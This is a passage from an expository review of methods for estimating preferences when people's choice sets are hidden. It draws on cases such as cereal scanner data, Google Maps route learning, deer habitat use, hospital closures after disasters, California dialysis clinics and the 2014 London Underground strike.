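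The travel website Expedia showed some users hotels in random order. Researchers used these data to test a model that estimates preferences and hidden choice sets together. According to the model's estimates, a hotel's position affected whether users noticed it but not how much they liked it, as expected with a random order. When estimated on hotels in positions three to ten, the model also predicted which ones would gain most from moving to the top two.

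The other application was Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program, in which people tend to keep the same plan year after year. Conventional models explain this with an average switching cost of $1,000 to $1,400 per person. When Abaluck and Adams allowed for inattention, the estimate fell to between $0 and $300. Most people who kept their plan had apparently not compared it with others, so keeping it is weak evidence of how much they liked it.

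### Repeated choices by the same household

Researchers do not need prices if they can observe the same people choosing several times. Suppose pie makes up a tenth of dinners in each of two towns. In the first town, nearly everyone eats pie occasionally, so most people probably have it available and usually prefer something else. In the second, a tenth of the people eat pie every night and nobody else eats it. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, would infer that few people in the second town consider pie, and that those who do choose it whenever they can.

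They prove that three choices per person can be enough to recover both the distribution of choice sets and how often people with each set choose each option. Each person's set must stay the same across their choices, and they must have some chance of choosing every option in it. With three choices per person, the population can have no more distinct choice sets than there are options. Longer records allow more sets. With five options, eleven choices per person are enough to allow all 31 possible sets, and with ten options, 21 choices are enough for all 1,023. Unlike most methods that integrate over choice sets, their method lets people with different sets have different tastes.

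The assumption that matters most for interpreting the results is that, among people with the same choice set and observed characteristics, one choice does not help predict the next. (A version for longer records allows each choice to depend on the one before.) A household that could buy any cereal but has always loved Kellogg's violates this assumption, because its first purchase predicts the others. The model would tend to classify it as considering only Kellogg's, and so treat a strong preference as a lack of options.

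Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to American scanner data from 2016 to 2018. They used three consecutive cereal purchases by each of 47,509 households in 34 markets, and grouped the products into store brands, General Mills, Kellogg's, Quaker and all others. They estimated that about 40 percent of households considered all five groups and about 16 percent considered only one. About 58 percent considered Quaker, compared with about 80 percent for each of the other groups.

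Estimating the choice sets changed the apparent response to prices. In the largest market, a model that included all five groups in every household's choice set implied that a 1 percent increase in Quaker's price would reduce its sales by 2.4 percent. With the estimated sets, the implied reduction was 0.7 percent. For Kellogg's it fell from 2.0 to 1.1 percent, and for the "other" group it hardly changed.

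The estimated sets are uncertain. With three purchases per household, the method allowed at most five of the 31 possible sets in each market. Aguiar and Kashaev also tested their estimator on simulated data with five options and five true sets. With 2,000 households, it recovered all five sets in 64 percent of trials under one design and 29 percent under another. With 50,000 households, the figures were 99.9 and 93.5 percent. The 34 cereal markets average about 1,400 households, so some of the estimated sets are probably wrong. The paper gives no margin of error for them.

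### Which assumptions could hold for video and text

Some passive records suit these methods well. Guevara mentions transit smart cards, phone location records and store scanner data, all of which can track one person or household through many similar choices. Videos and texts usually lack the data these methods need.

| Requirement | Scanner and smart-card data | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
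| Several choices by the same person | Yes, through a card or household number | Seldom, except from fixed cameras and regular uploaders | Mainly diaries and letters |
| The same options each time | Plausible over a few weeks for groceries | Doubtful when clips show different places | Doubtful over the months a diary covers |
| A measured cost that varies | Prices, or travel times | Sometimes a distance or a queue | Only if the writer mentions it |
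| A known list of possible choices | Products or routes | The researcher must define it | The researcher must define it |

Pooling data from different people could make up for the lack of repeated choices. Crawford and colleagues suggest that if children on the same street attend the same school, a researcher might assume they can all reach the same fast-food outlets. Any outlet that one child visits then belongs in every child's choice set. According to Guevara, a study of public transport similarly pooled travelers who made the same trip at the same time of day. Its model, fitted to three weeks of data, predicted routes in the fourth week better than the usual rules of thumb for guessing which routes people consider.

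A fixed camera in a canteen could also support the assumption of a shared menu, since every customer passes the same counter. But one customer may be vegetarian and another short of money, and pooling their records would put steak in both of their choice sets. Unrelated clips of people eating at home give no comparable reason to assume a shared menu. For those clips, a researcher may have to settle for bounds like those Barseghyan and colleagues calculate from a minimum number of options, and would have to guess that minimum.

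Queues in the canteen footage might also serve as a substitute for prices. A minute in the soup queue is about as unwelcome to a customer as a minute in the steak queue, so a researcher could check whether the two queues affect demand symmetrically. Unlike a listed price, a queue grows when more people want the dish. If the steak is unusually good on Friday, the footage will show a long queue and high demand together, and the researcher could mistake the effect of the steak's quality for an effect of the queue.

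## Reconstructing the options from the surroundings

The canteen camera films the counter as well as the customers, so a researcher can see part of the menu in the footage. Researchers often fill in missing choice sets this way, taking the options from a map, a shop's shelves or the behavior of people in a similar position. The method works especially well for roads because mapmakers have already recorded them.

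### Routes a driver could have taken

A road map can show the routes a driver could have taken but that are missing from a location trace. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a map and GPS data to learn what taxi drivers look for in a route. They collected the data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, which they described by road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They looked for the weights on these features that made the drivers' routes most probable.

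The model is the logit formula with whole routes as the options. A city has far too many routes to list, but an algorithm can add them up by working backward from the destination:

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(a)) · Z(s′), with the sum running over every road a that leaves junction s.

Here r(a) is the reward for driving along road a, and s′ is the junction at its far end. Z equals 1 at the destination. A driver at s takes road a with probability exp(r(a)) · Z(s′) / Z(s). Multiplying these probabilities along a route gives exp(total reward) / Z(starting point), which is the logit formula with the denominator summed over every route.

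Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road. The formula gives the shared road a probability of 2/3 and each route a probability of 1/3. An older kind of model scores each road only by the best route that continues from it. It gives the two first roads equal probabilities, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Fitting the two models to the same trips on the same map would therefore lead to different conclusions about tastes.

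Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 7,403 trips that they had not used to estimate the weights. The model's predicted route matched at least 90 percent of the distance on 53 percent of trips, compared with 43 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. To save time and limit routes that go in circles, they included only "reasonably good paths" instead of every possible route. The weights depend partly on that decision, because it determines which routes count as rejected.

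Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to the world's roads. They used 110 million training routes from people navigating with Google Maps, and a network of 200 million road segments. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the entire route. The fastest route matched for 38.9 percent of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8 percent, and the learned rewards raised it to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of about 16 percent over the hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters, tested in fewer cities, the relative gain was about 24 percent.

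In this model, a turn that the map forbids has a reward of minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, this has the same effect as removing the turn from the menu. The formula can't distinguish a road that nobody can use from one that nobody is willing to use, so mistakes in the map distort the rewards. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a street as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the street. The model had a separate adjustable reward for every road segment, and it gave this one a large positive reward to cancel the error, which could be misread as a strong preference for the street.

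Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, give six possible explanations for a commuter's detour around a toll road. The commuter may dislike the toll, have to reach a child's school by a deadline, lack access to a vehicle or not know about the road. The road may have been congested, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible enough reward function can fit the observed route whichever explanation is correct. Predicting today's routes accurately is therefore weak evidence about preferences, and the review finds only limited evidence on how well these models predict responses to real interventions.

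A map also contains many more routes than any driver considers. Researchers often generate a short list of routes, but Tran and colleagues warn that this can bias the estimates unless the model corrects for how the researchers drew up the list. Guevara raised the same problem about choice sets built from past purchases.

*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) compared models with and without such a list, using 131,792 car trips in three districts of Seoul. It measured overlap as the number of road segments that the predicted and actual routes shared, divided by the number in either route.

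| Model | Routes it allows | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit adjusted for overlapping routes | 10 shortest | 0.527 |
| The same with a neural network | 10 shortest | 0.533 |
| Logit that chooses road by road | Any | 0.422 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Any | 0.445 |
| Model of traffic flows | Any | 0.489 |
| Quickest route by perceived travel time | Any | 0.666 |

For the two models with ten routes, the researchers averaged the overlap across those routes, weighted by probability. For the road-by-road logit and inverse reinforcement learning, they took the best of thirty simulated routes. These two models still scored lowest, so allowing every route evidently doesn't help in itself. It may even do harm by filling the denominator with routes nobody would think of.

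The most accurate model was Kim and colleagues' own. It assumes that drivers take whichever route seems quickest to them, and estimates how long each road seems to take. In one example, two drivers made the same journey at 11 a.m. The fastest route took 11.5 minutes, but one driver chose a route that took 13.6 minutes and the other chose one that took 12.6. According to the model, the first driver thought the fastest route would take 25.9 minutes and the route they chose would take 17.7.

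Kim and colleagues had no direct evidence of what either driver thought. Many sets of perceived times fit the same trip, since doubling them all leaves the quickest-seeming route unchanged, so they added a penalty that keeps perceived times close to measured ones. A driver who had never heard of the fastest route, or who disliked its left turns, could have made the same trip, and the model would have represented either case as a belief about travel time. The model also used each driver's past driving style, but removing this information lowered the overlap only from 0.666 to 0.660.

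Other people's trips can help confirm that an option was available. Kim and colleagues selected 546 pairs of starting points and destinations with at least five trips each, nearly all by different routes. Those routes were evidently passable, so a driver who took one could probably have taken the others, but may not have known they existed.

Even a perfect map shows only the routes to the driver's destination, not where else the driver could have gone or whether staying home was possible. Choosing where to go, or whether to go at all, probably reveals more about a person's values than choosing between two roads, but the options are much harder to list. Tran and colleagues mention people who seem to prefer staying home but actually have a child to look after or no transport they can use.

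### Habitat an animal could have used

Ecologists have long faced the same problem with animals. They track an animal with GPS and compare where it went with where it could have gone. According to *Practical guidance on characterizing availability in resource selection functions*, researchers typically use random locations to represent where it could have gone, and often make the comparison with logistic regression. If 30 percent of a deer's locations are in woodland but only 10 percent of the random ones are, the ratio of use to availability is 3, and the deer appears to prefer woodland. *The interpretation of habitat preference metrics under use–availability designs* (2010) points out that such a preference depends on both the animal's recorded locations and the locations chosen to represent availability.

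A ratio above 1 means that the deer seems to prefer a habitat, and a ratio below 1 means that it seems to avoid that habitat. Johnson (1980), in *The comparison of usage and availability measurements for evaluating resource preference*, argued that the result can depend on what the researcher counts as available. For example, the deer's surroundings might also include meadow and farmland, which the researcher could count or leave out.

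| Habitat | Use | Availability | Ratio | Ratio without farmland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland | 30% | 10% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Meadow | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Farmland | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | |

At first, the deer seems to prefer meadow. Then the researcher learns that fences keep deer off most of the farmland and leaves farmland out of the analysis. Meadow now accounts for 62.5 percent of the remaining use (50 out of 80) and 75 percent of the remaining land (30 out of 40). Its ratio of use to availability falls to 0.83, so the deer seems to avoid meadow, although its behavior has not changed.

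Woodland's ratio is 1.8 times meadow's in both columns, just as the odds of taking the bus instead of walking in the logit example did not depend on having a car. The labels "preferred" and "avoided" are less stable because they depend on how a habitat compares with the average of everything the researcher counted as available.

Johnson's solution was to rank the habitats by use and by availability, and compare the ranks. Meadow is first in use and second in availability, while woodland is second in use and third in availability. Each ranks one place higher in use, so they tie. Without farmland, meadow is first and woodland second on both lists, so they tie again. The result no longer depends on whether farmland, the doubtful habitat, is included, but the ranks don't show the 1.8-fold difference between meadow and woodland.

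Johnson also distinguished several levels of selection. A species occupies a region, and an individual settles in part of it, uses some habitats there more than others, and eats some of the food it finds. A deer that settled in a wooded valley because it likes woodland may then spend no more time among the trees than the wooded share of the valley would predict. A study confined to the valley would then find no preference for woodland. Similarly, a study confined to a vegetarian's kitchen would find no rejection of meat, because the vegetarian already rejected it at the shop and brought none home.

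### How people learn from rejected options

People also infer each other's preferences from behavior. In *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp asked whether someone who hears that a friend saw a comedy should conclude that the friend likes comedies. They noted that the answer probably depends on what else was playing.

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested how people use such information. They gave students 47 cards, each showing which bag of candy a fictional person had chosen and which bags, if any, that person had turned down. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X.

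The researchers compared the students' order with a model that combines the logit formula with Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, with a 40 percent chance of being worth 2 before the observer sees the choice.

| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 40% |
| X and A | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
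| X | A, or B | 56% |

The first choice provides no evidence about X because both bags contained it. The last choice provides the most evidence because the person took X alone and turned down two other candies.

The students' average order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the full model's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another group judged how well the person tolerated electric shock X from choices between sets of shocks, and the correlation was 0.90. For candy, the researchers also tried ranking the choices only by how likely someone who liked X best would be to make them, which gave a correlation of −0.51. This ranking treated taking the only bag on offer as the strongest evidence of liking X, because a person with one option is certain to take it. An observer who infers a wish to fast from the starving person's empty plate makes the same mistake.

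In a second experiment with 160 online participants, some compared two people whose choices gave conflicting clues. One chose a bag containing candies X and A over two other bags of two candies each. The other chose X alone over two single candies. The first person gave up more candies, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but may have chosen the bag for A. The model slightly favored the second person as the one who likes X more, and so did the participants.

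These experiments are good evidence that people can reason sensibly from a menu. They don't show how well people reconstruct a missing one, because the researchers displayed every option. The choosers were also fictional, so the researchers could not compare the participants' judgments with anyone's real tastes.

### Alternatives in video and text

A video frame can suggest what else a person might have done. *LangForce* (2026) describes a scene with several bowls, a stove and a drawer, in which a robot could put a bowl on the stove or in the drawer. The researchers trained one model to control the robot from images and written instructions, and another from images alone. On three sets of tasks where each scene had only one task, the image-only model succeeded between 86 and 99.6 percent of the time. On a fourth set, where the same scene had several tasks, it succeeded 9.8 percent of the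 time, compared with 97.4 percent for the model with instructions.

The image showed several possible acts but not which one the instructions called for. The high scores on the other sets suggest a further problem with using a model to list alternatives. If every training video of a scene shows the same act, the model may learn to associate the scene with that act alone.

*VisualActBench* (2025) tests whether models that process images and text can propose suitable actions for the situation in a video. This is related to reconstructing a person's options, but the person in the video may not have been able to take the proposed action. For example, a model may sensibly suggest mopping up a spill when the person who walked past it had no mop.

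Text can be better evidence because writers sometimes mention what they turned down. Suppose a diarist writes, "I nearly took the train, but the bus was half the price." This shows that the writer considered the train and why they rejected it. It also establishes that they had at least two options, the minimum that Barseghyan and colleagues' bounds require. But if the diarist writes, "I wanted to take the train, but it was full," the train was not in the choice set. A researcher has to separate the options that writers refused from those they never had. If a diary never mentions the train, the writer may still have been able to take it.

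Language models could do this reading on a large scale. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) prompts a model to read a written chain of reasoning and list every answer considered before the final one. The model may not add answers that the text doesn't mention, except the correct one, which the researchers wanted for a multiple-choice question. Someone reconstructing a choice set would need to drop that exception.

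*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) prompts a language model to list alternatives even if the text leaves them out. The model is given a short story about two people who could share something, such as food or information, along with what they did. It then lists the actions they were "realistically choosing between". The model is instructed to respond like a regular adult from the United States, so the list probably reflects what is usual there and may miss whatever was unusual about the people in the story. The model is also given the question an observer will try to answer from the list, which could influence the alternatives it proposes.

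The wording of the prompt may matter too. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), twelve language models chose among four responses to moral dilemmas, including a compromise and a response that reframed the problem. All twelve chose the compromise or the reframed response less often with a neutral prompt than with the original prompt, which asked them to consider ethics, practicality and resolving the conflict. The researchers measured which options the models chose, but the options that models list could be just as sensitive to wording.

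A direct test would compare a model's list of options with a menu recorded at the time. Abaluck and Adams's laboratory data would suit this test, since the experimenters knew which goods each participant could choose. When no such record exists, a researcher can at least vary the prompt and check whether the conclusions about preferences change.

### Present but not available

Surroundings reveal, at best, the feasible set. A camera in a shop could film all forty laptops from the earlier example, but not the customer's budget or which three the customer compared. Some options are also present but not allowed. An office worker may walk past a tray of sandwiches because they are reserved for a meeting, but on film this would look like a lack of appetite.

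*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements through a simple simulated world. Human volunteers who were shown the same movements gave a range of explanations. Someone who walks past a café may dislike it, think it is closed or not know it is there, and a map that includes the café is consistent with all three.

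## Changes in the available options as natural experiments

The footage of a thousand dinners, 70 percent soup and 30 percent steak, does not show whether the soup eaters preferred soup or could not get steak. A second film made after steak has become available to everyone can help, because any soup eaters who prefer steak would then switch.

Suppose the share of diners eating steak rises from 30 to 55 percent. The 25 percent who switched prefer steak, provided soup was still available to them, and the 45 percent who kept eating soup prefer soup. The other 30 percent ate steak both times and may never have had soup available, so their preference is unknown. Between 45 and 75 percent of diners therefore prefer soup, whereas the first film alone allowed anything from 0 to 100 percent. Putting soup in every kitchen as well would show what the other 30 percent prefer.

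Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because something other than a researcher changes people's options. The change must be exogenous, meaning that its cause is unrelated to the preferences of the people affected. If a butcher opens in a town because steak is becoming fashionable there, people may eat more steak because of the fashion as well as the shop. The change must also not affect people's tastes or knowledge, as it would if the butcher handed out recipes that introduced people to a dish they had never considered. Finally, people must notice the change. Steak at the back of a freezer that nobody opens enlarges the feasible set but not the choice set, and an observer would mistake the unchanged dinners for a preference for soup.

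### A wider choice of hospitals in England

A reform of the English National Health Service came fairly close to a natural experiment in which only the available options change. From January 2006, patients whose doctor referred them to a hospital had to be offered a choice of five. *Free to choose?* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, 2016) used the reform to study how patients choose a hospital for heart bypass surgery. About 30 hospitals performed the surgery, and that group hardly changed around the time of the reform, so the main difference was in which of them a patient could use. Treatment was free, so the likely reasons for choosing one hospital over another were distance, waiting time and quality of care.

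Once the restrictions ended, patients responded more to the quality of care. The researchers estimated that this led to a modest fall in deaths and a substantial gain in patients' welfare. An earlier version of the study, *Free to Choose?* (2012), used a somewhat different model and measured quality by each hospital's death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. It found that when the death rate at an average hospital rose by one standard deviation, the resulting drop in its market share was 5 percent larger after the reform than before. If patients had been as responsive before the reform as they were after it, about ten more a year would have survived, a 3 percent fall in deaths. Most patients' response to waiting times did not change significantly.

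The two versions represent the same change in behavior differently. The 2012 model allows patients to put a different weight on quality once the reform begins. Taken literally, this means that patients started to care more about surviving surgery. The 2016 model includes the removal of the restrictions, so patients can start choosing better hospitals because they now have access to them, even if their tastes stay the same. The 2016 explanation is much more plausible, but a researcher who had the hospital records and didn't know about the reform could easily have concluded that patients' tastes had changed.

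The reform was not a clean experiment, because it came with a website on hospital performance that gave patients and doctors information as well as options. Doctors and patients also choose a hospital together, and researchers cannot separate their preferences using these data. According to the online appendix to the 2016 article, an earlier trial, from July 2002 to November 2003, already allowed heart patients who had waited more than six months to change hospitals. Some patients treated before 2006 therefore had more choice than the reform's official date suggests.

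### Where people go when an option disappears

Removing an option gives different information from adding one, because it shows what people choose when they can't have their favorite. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio, the share of an option's former choosers who move to a given alternative:

diversion from j to k = (share choosing k afterward − share choosing k before) / share choosing j before

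If a hospital with 20 percent of patients closes and a neighboring hospital's share rises from 30 to 42 percent, the diversion ratio to the neighbor is 12/20, or 60 percent. Economists also calculate diversion ratios for small price increases, where the denominator is the number of customers who leave because of the increase.

A simple logit model predicts diversion ratios from the original shares alone. If the town in the commuting example banned cars, the model would predict that three-quarters of the drivers switch to the bus and one-quarter to walking. A real ban could prove this wrong, for example if the drivers live far from work and hardly any of them would walk.

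Shops often remove options by running out of stock. Suppose 100 customers visit a vending machine in random order, and 60 of them want chips while 40 want chocolate. The machine holds 30 bags of chips, which run out after about 50 customers. Of the 30 later customers who wanted chips, half buy chocolate instead and half leave. The machine has sold 30 bags of chips and 55 chocolate bars, so chocolate looks nearly twice as popular as chips. *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution*, which also used vending machines, describes how sales understate the demand for products that run out and overstate the demand for their substitutes.

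The same event becomes useful if the researcher knows when the chips ran out. The share of customers buying chocolate rose from 40 percent before that point to 70 percent after it. Dividing this 30-point rise by the 60 percent who had been buying chips gives the correct diversion ratio of 50 percent.

Conlon and Mortimer (2008), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, collected data of this kind from 54 vending machines, using a wireless system that recorded the stock every four hours. If a product ran out between two readings, they could not tell whether a given purchase came before or after it ran out, so they developed a procedure that allows for both possibilities. Taking availability into account significantly changed the demand estimates, and the corrected model predicted significantly larger effects of stock-outs on profits.

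Stock-outs usually depend partly on demand, because products run out soonest where people want them most. A researcher who compares vending machines that have run out of chips with machines that haven't may partly be comparing customers with different tastes for chips. A stock-out caused by a late delivery would be a better experiment, because the delay is less likely to depend on what customers want.

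### Hospitals closed by disasters

Earthquakes and storms close hospitals regardless of how popular they are. *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) studied six American hospitals that closed after four disasters. The 1994 Northridge earthquake closed one in Santa Monica, tornadoes closed one in rural Georgia in 2007 and one in a suburb of Oklahoma City in 2013, and Superstorm Sandy closed three in New York in 2012. The researchers fitted eight versions of the logit model to admissions from before each disaster and predicted what share of the closed hospital's patients would go to each remaining hospital. They then compared 94 of these predicted shares, called diversion ratios, with the observed ones.

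All eight models underestimated the large diversions. When a hospital took in 20 percent of the displaced patients, one of the better models had typically predicted about 15 percent. The models predicted too few patients at nearby hospitals and too many at distant ones. One likely reason is that people who used the closed hospital disliked traveling more than similar people in the same area. Allowing for differences in this preference that patients' records don't show reduced the bias by 20 to 25 percent.

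Raval and colleagues give an example in which hidden choice sets cause the error. Half of all patients use a hospital that is about to close, 15 percent use hospital A and 35 percent use hospital B. A logit model based on these shares predicts that 30 percent of the displaced patients will go to A and 70 percent to B. Suppose there are two doctors, here called Lee and Shah, each with half the patients. Lee refers 40 percent of patients to the closing hospital and 30 percent each to A and B. Shah refers 60 percent to the closing hospital, 40 percent to B and none to A. Lee's patients make up 40 percent of those displaced, and they divide equally between A and B. The other 60 percent are Shah's, and they all go to B. The true diversion ratios are therefore 20 percent to A and 80 percent to B.

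The model in this example matches the original shares perfectly, and its mistake becomes visible only after the closure. Similarly, the real models that predicted more individual patients' choices correctly were not consistently better at predicting diversion ratios.

An observed diversion ratio measures patients' second choices only if the disaster does not change patients' tastes, the mix of patients or the remaining hospitals. Raval and colleagues left out the weeks around each disaster and checked the damage. The Georgia tornado, for example, cut a narrow path through one town and spared the surrounding countryside. Monthly admissions still fell by 3 to 11 percent in five of the six areas, so some patients evidently moved away, delayed treatment or went without it. But leaving out the worst-damaged neighborhoods, where possible, did not improve the models' performance, which suggests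 that damage to homes was not the main problem.

Some patients may also have followed their doctors to a new hospital, and this is harder to dismiss. After Hurricane Sandy closed NYU Langone, Lenox Hill Hospital welcomed its doctors, and NYU's regular doctors then made 45 percent of their admissions there. One model had predicted that 7 percent of the displaced patients would go to Lenox Hill, but 20 percent did. If patients went there to follow a doctor, their choice shows little about how they had ranked the two hospitals before the storm.

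### Predictions for people whose options changed most

In a companion paper, *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (2021), Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson used the same closures to compare a logit model with machine learning. They trained both types of model on admissions from before the disasters, then used them to predict each patient's hospital afterward. The best machine learning methods predicted correctly for 46 percent of patients, compared with 40 percent for the logit and 29 percent for always guessing the area's most popular hospital.

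The advantage of machine learning was smallest for patients who had probably lost their preferred hospital. The two best methods, which combine many decision trees, made 24 percent more correct predictions than the logit for types of patients who had rarely used the closed hospital, but only 12 percent more for types who had used it more than 30 percent of the time. The Georgia hospital had treated half of all patients in its area. For the types of patients there who had used it at least half the time, every machine learning method did worse than the logit.

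The researchers considered whether the tree-based methods had divided patients into groups that were too small, but larger groups did not help. They think the logit held up better because it includes travel time, which economists already knew matters to patients. The machine learning methods could use zip codes to learn where patients from each area went, but their inputs did not identify distance as the reason. That information became more useful when the usual hospital closed.

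An algorithm trained on passive records could have the same weakness, and testing it on more records of the same kind would not reveal it. In the hospital study, the methods that did best on held-out data from before the disasters also did best on average afterward. The reversal appeared only among the patients whose options changed most.

### Separating what people want from what they can get

A hospital closure shows where that hospital's patients go next, but not what everyone would choose if every hospital would take them. *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2025) establishes what data a researcher needs to identify preferences and choice sets together, without strong assumptions about the form of either. The data must include one variable that changes how much people want an option but not whether they can have it, and another that does the reverse.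 Among otherwise similar people, both variables must be unrelated to tastes or circumstances the researcher cannot observe.

Suppose a town has one clinic. How far patients live from it affects how much they want to go, and how busy it is affects whether it admits them. The table shows the share of patients who attend.

| | Clinic has space | Clinic is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient lives nearby | 60% | 45% |
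| Patient lives far away | 40% | 32% |

When the clinic has space, it loses 20 percent of patients to distance. It would admit these people, but they would come only if they lived nearby. When the clinic is busy, it loses 13 percent to distance. The difference, 7 percent, is the share of patients who would come only if they lived nearby and whom the clinic would admit only when it has space. Repeating the subtraction for many distances and levels of crowding gives the joint distribution of how far people would travel and how easily they gain admission. Agarwal and Somaini prove that the same approach works with several clinics.

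The method still requires assumptions, for instance that a clinic never becomes more willing to admit the same patient as it gets busier. The results also apply only to the range of distances and crowding in the data. If the clinic turns some people away even at its emptiest, there is no way to tell from the data whether those people wanted to go.

Agarwal and Somaini prove that if nothing shifts the choice sets and some people lack some of the options, preferences are not identified even when distance takes every possible value. For example, if 60 percent of the people living next door to a clinic attend it, the other 40 percent may dislike it or may have been refused. Methods that don't use a variable that shifts the choice sets, such as Abaluck and Adams's method based on price changes, rely on more specific models of how choice sets form or of what people want.

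For vending machines, the time since the last refill could be the variable that shifts choice sets. It affects whether any chips are left, and customers who arrive long after a refill probably like chips as much as those who arrive soon after one.

### Dialysis clinics in California

Agarwal and Somaini applied their result to kidney dialysis. Patients typically need several hours of treatment three times a week, so they care a good deal about how far away a clinic is. Agarwal and Somaini assume that clinics ignore this distance when deciding whom to admit. Clinics have a limited number of machines and nurses. Prices play little part, because public insurance covers nearly everyone. The data included about 550 clinics and more than 40,000 people who started dialysis in California between 2015 and 2018.

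The number of patients at a clinic is a poor measure of whether it has space, because popular and growing clinics have many patients. Over the whole period, a clinic was slightly more likely to take on someone new when it had more patients than its own average. The study therefore estimated each clinic's normal caseload from its trend and measured how far above or below normal it was on the day a patient started treatment. Each extra patient above normal lengthened the time until the clinic's next new patient by about 1.6 percent. New patients also traveled farther when the clinics near them were unusually full.

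If patients avoid crowded clinics, caseload would affect their preferences as well as their choice sets. Agarwal and Somaini respond to this concern by noting that a clinic's excess caseload is almost unrelated to its excess a year later, with a correlation of 0.06. Someone choosing a clinic for years of treatment therefore has little reason to avoid one that is temporarily crowded.

The researchers estimate that a patient had only a 59.1 percent chance of admission to their first-choice clinic. A model that ignores this assumes that everyone attends the clinic they like best, so it treats the largest clinics as the most desirable. It underestimates demand for clinics that turn many people away and overestimates demand for the clinics where those people end up. The researchers also tried a shortcut: letting every patient choose any clinic but adding a dislike of high caseloads. This did little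 to correct the estimates of how many people wanted each clinic most.

The figure of 59.1 percent depends on more assumptions than the theorem does. Fourteen clinics, roughly the average number within ten miles of a patient, can form 16,384 choice sets, which is too many to estimate without further assumptions. Agarwal and Somaini therefore assumed that unobserved tastes and admission decisions follow normal distributions. They also assumed that clinics' decisions about a patient are unrelated to one another once the patient's recorded characteristics are taken into account. That may be wrong if a patient has a complicated illness that the data don't record, because several clinics might refuse the patient for that same reason.

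Different changes also reveal the preferences of different people. A clinic that becomes slightly less convenient loses patients who were nearly indifferent between it and another clinic, whereas one that becomes slightly fuller loses patients it had only just been willing to admit, who may have strongly preferred it. In the estimated model, the share of an independent clinic's lost patients who moved to the two largest chains (the diversion ratio) was usually higher when the clinic became less attractive than when it became harder to enter. A diversion ratio measured after one kind of change may therefore be a poor predictor of where patients would go after another.

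### The 2014 London Underground strike

A strike on the London Underground is a harder case, because it changed people's choices even after all their options had returned. The strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of February 5 and 6, 2014, and every station was open again on February 7. Commuters who had been taking their favorite route before the strike should then have gone back to it.

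Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, followed 18,113 regular commuters through their travel cards, which record the stations where a journey begins and ends. Of these, 6,946 had made exactly the same trip on all ten working mornings before the strike. On February 14, a week after normal service resumed, the share of this group making a different trip was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had traveled differently during the strike than among those who had kept to their usual trip. This suggests that about one in twenty of those who traveled differently had found a trip they liked better.

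This is the highest of several estimates. People who took another route during the strike may have been more willing to change anyway. Comparing commuters whose usual stations had closed with everyone else gave a difference of 2.6 points. Identifying affected commuters by unusual travel times gave 1.2 to 2.8 points. Larcom and colleagues argue that these figures are too low, because the comparison groups include people who did have to change their route. For example, the cards do not show where people changed trains, so a commuter whose connecting station had closed could count as unaffected.

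Some commuters had probably not known about the better route. The Underground map shows how the lines connect but badly distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 meters apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them. In most of the comparisons, the strike had a larger effect on commuters whose home station was in an area the map distorts more. There was also some evidence of a larger effect on people who had been using slower lines. On average, affected commuters cut their travel time by about 1 percent more than others did, or roughly 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip.

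The commuters who later switched for good had made the same trip ten mornings in a row in January while the new route was open. Their habit did not reveal a preference for the old route over the new one, because the new route was in their feasible set but apparently not in their consideration set. To anyone with only the January records, the habit would have looked like a strong and consistent preference.

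The original inference could still be defended if these commuters had sensibly decided that looking for a better route was not worth the trouble. Larcom and colleagues used a published estimate of the value of commuting time to calculate that, for this to be true, trying one new route for a day would have had to cost a commuter more than £380. That seems far too much, but the calculation assumes that commuters correctly judged how much time they were likely to save, and those who expected to save nothing had no reason to look.

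Another possibility is that the strike changed people's habits or tastes. The researchers think two days is too short for a new habit to form, and many commuters kept experimenting after the strike before they settled on a route. One commuter who had always traveled to Canary Wharf from Sydenham started from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two starting stations for a while, and then kept to Elverson Road.

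Most affected commuters went back to their usual trip. For those who had tried another route, going back is better evidence of a preference than their January habit was, because they now knew something about an alternative. But the alternatives hardly got a fair trial, because trains were fewer and more crowded than usual, and rain on the first morning discouraged walking and cycling.

### Events that video and text archives might contain

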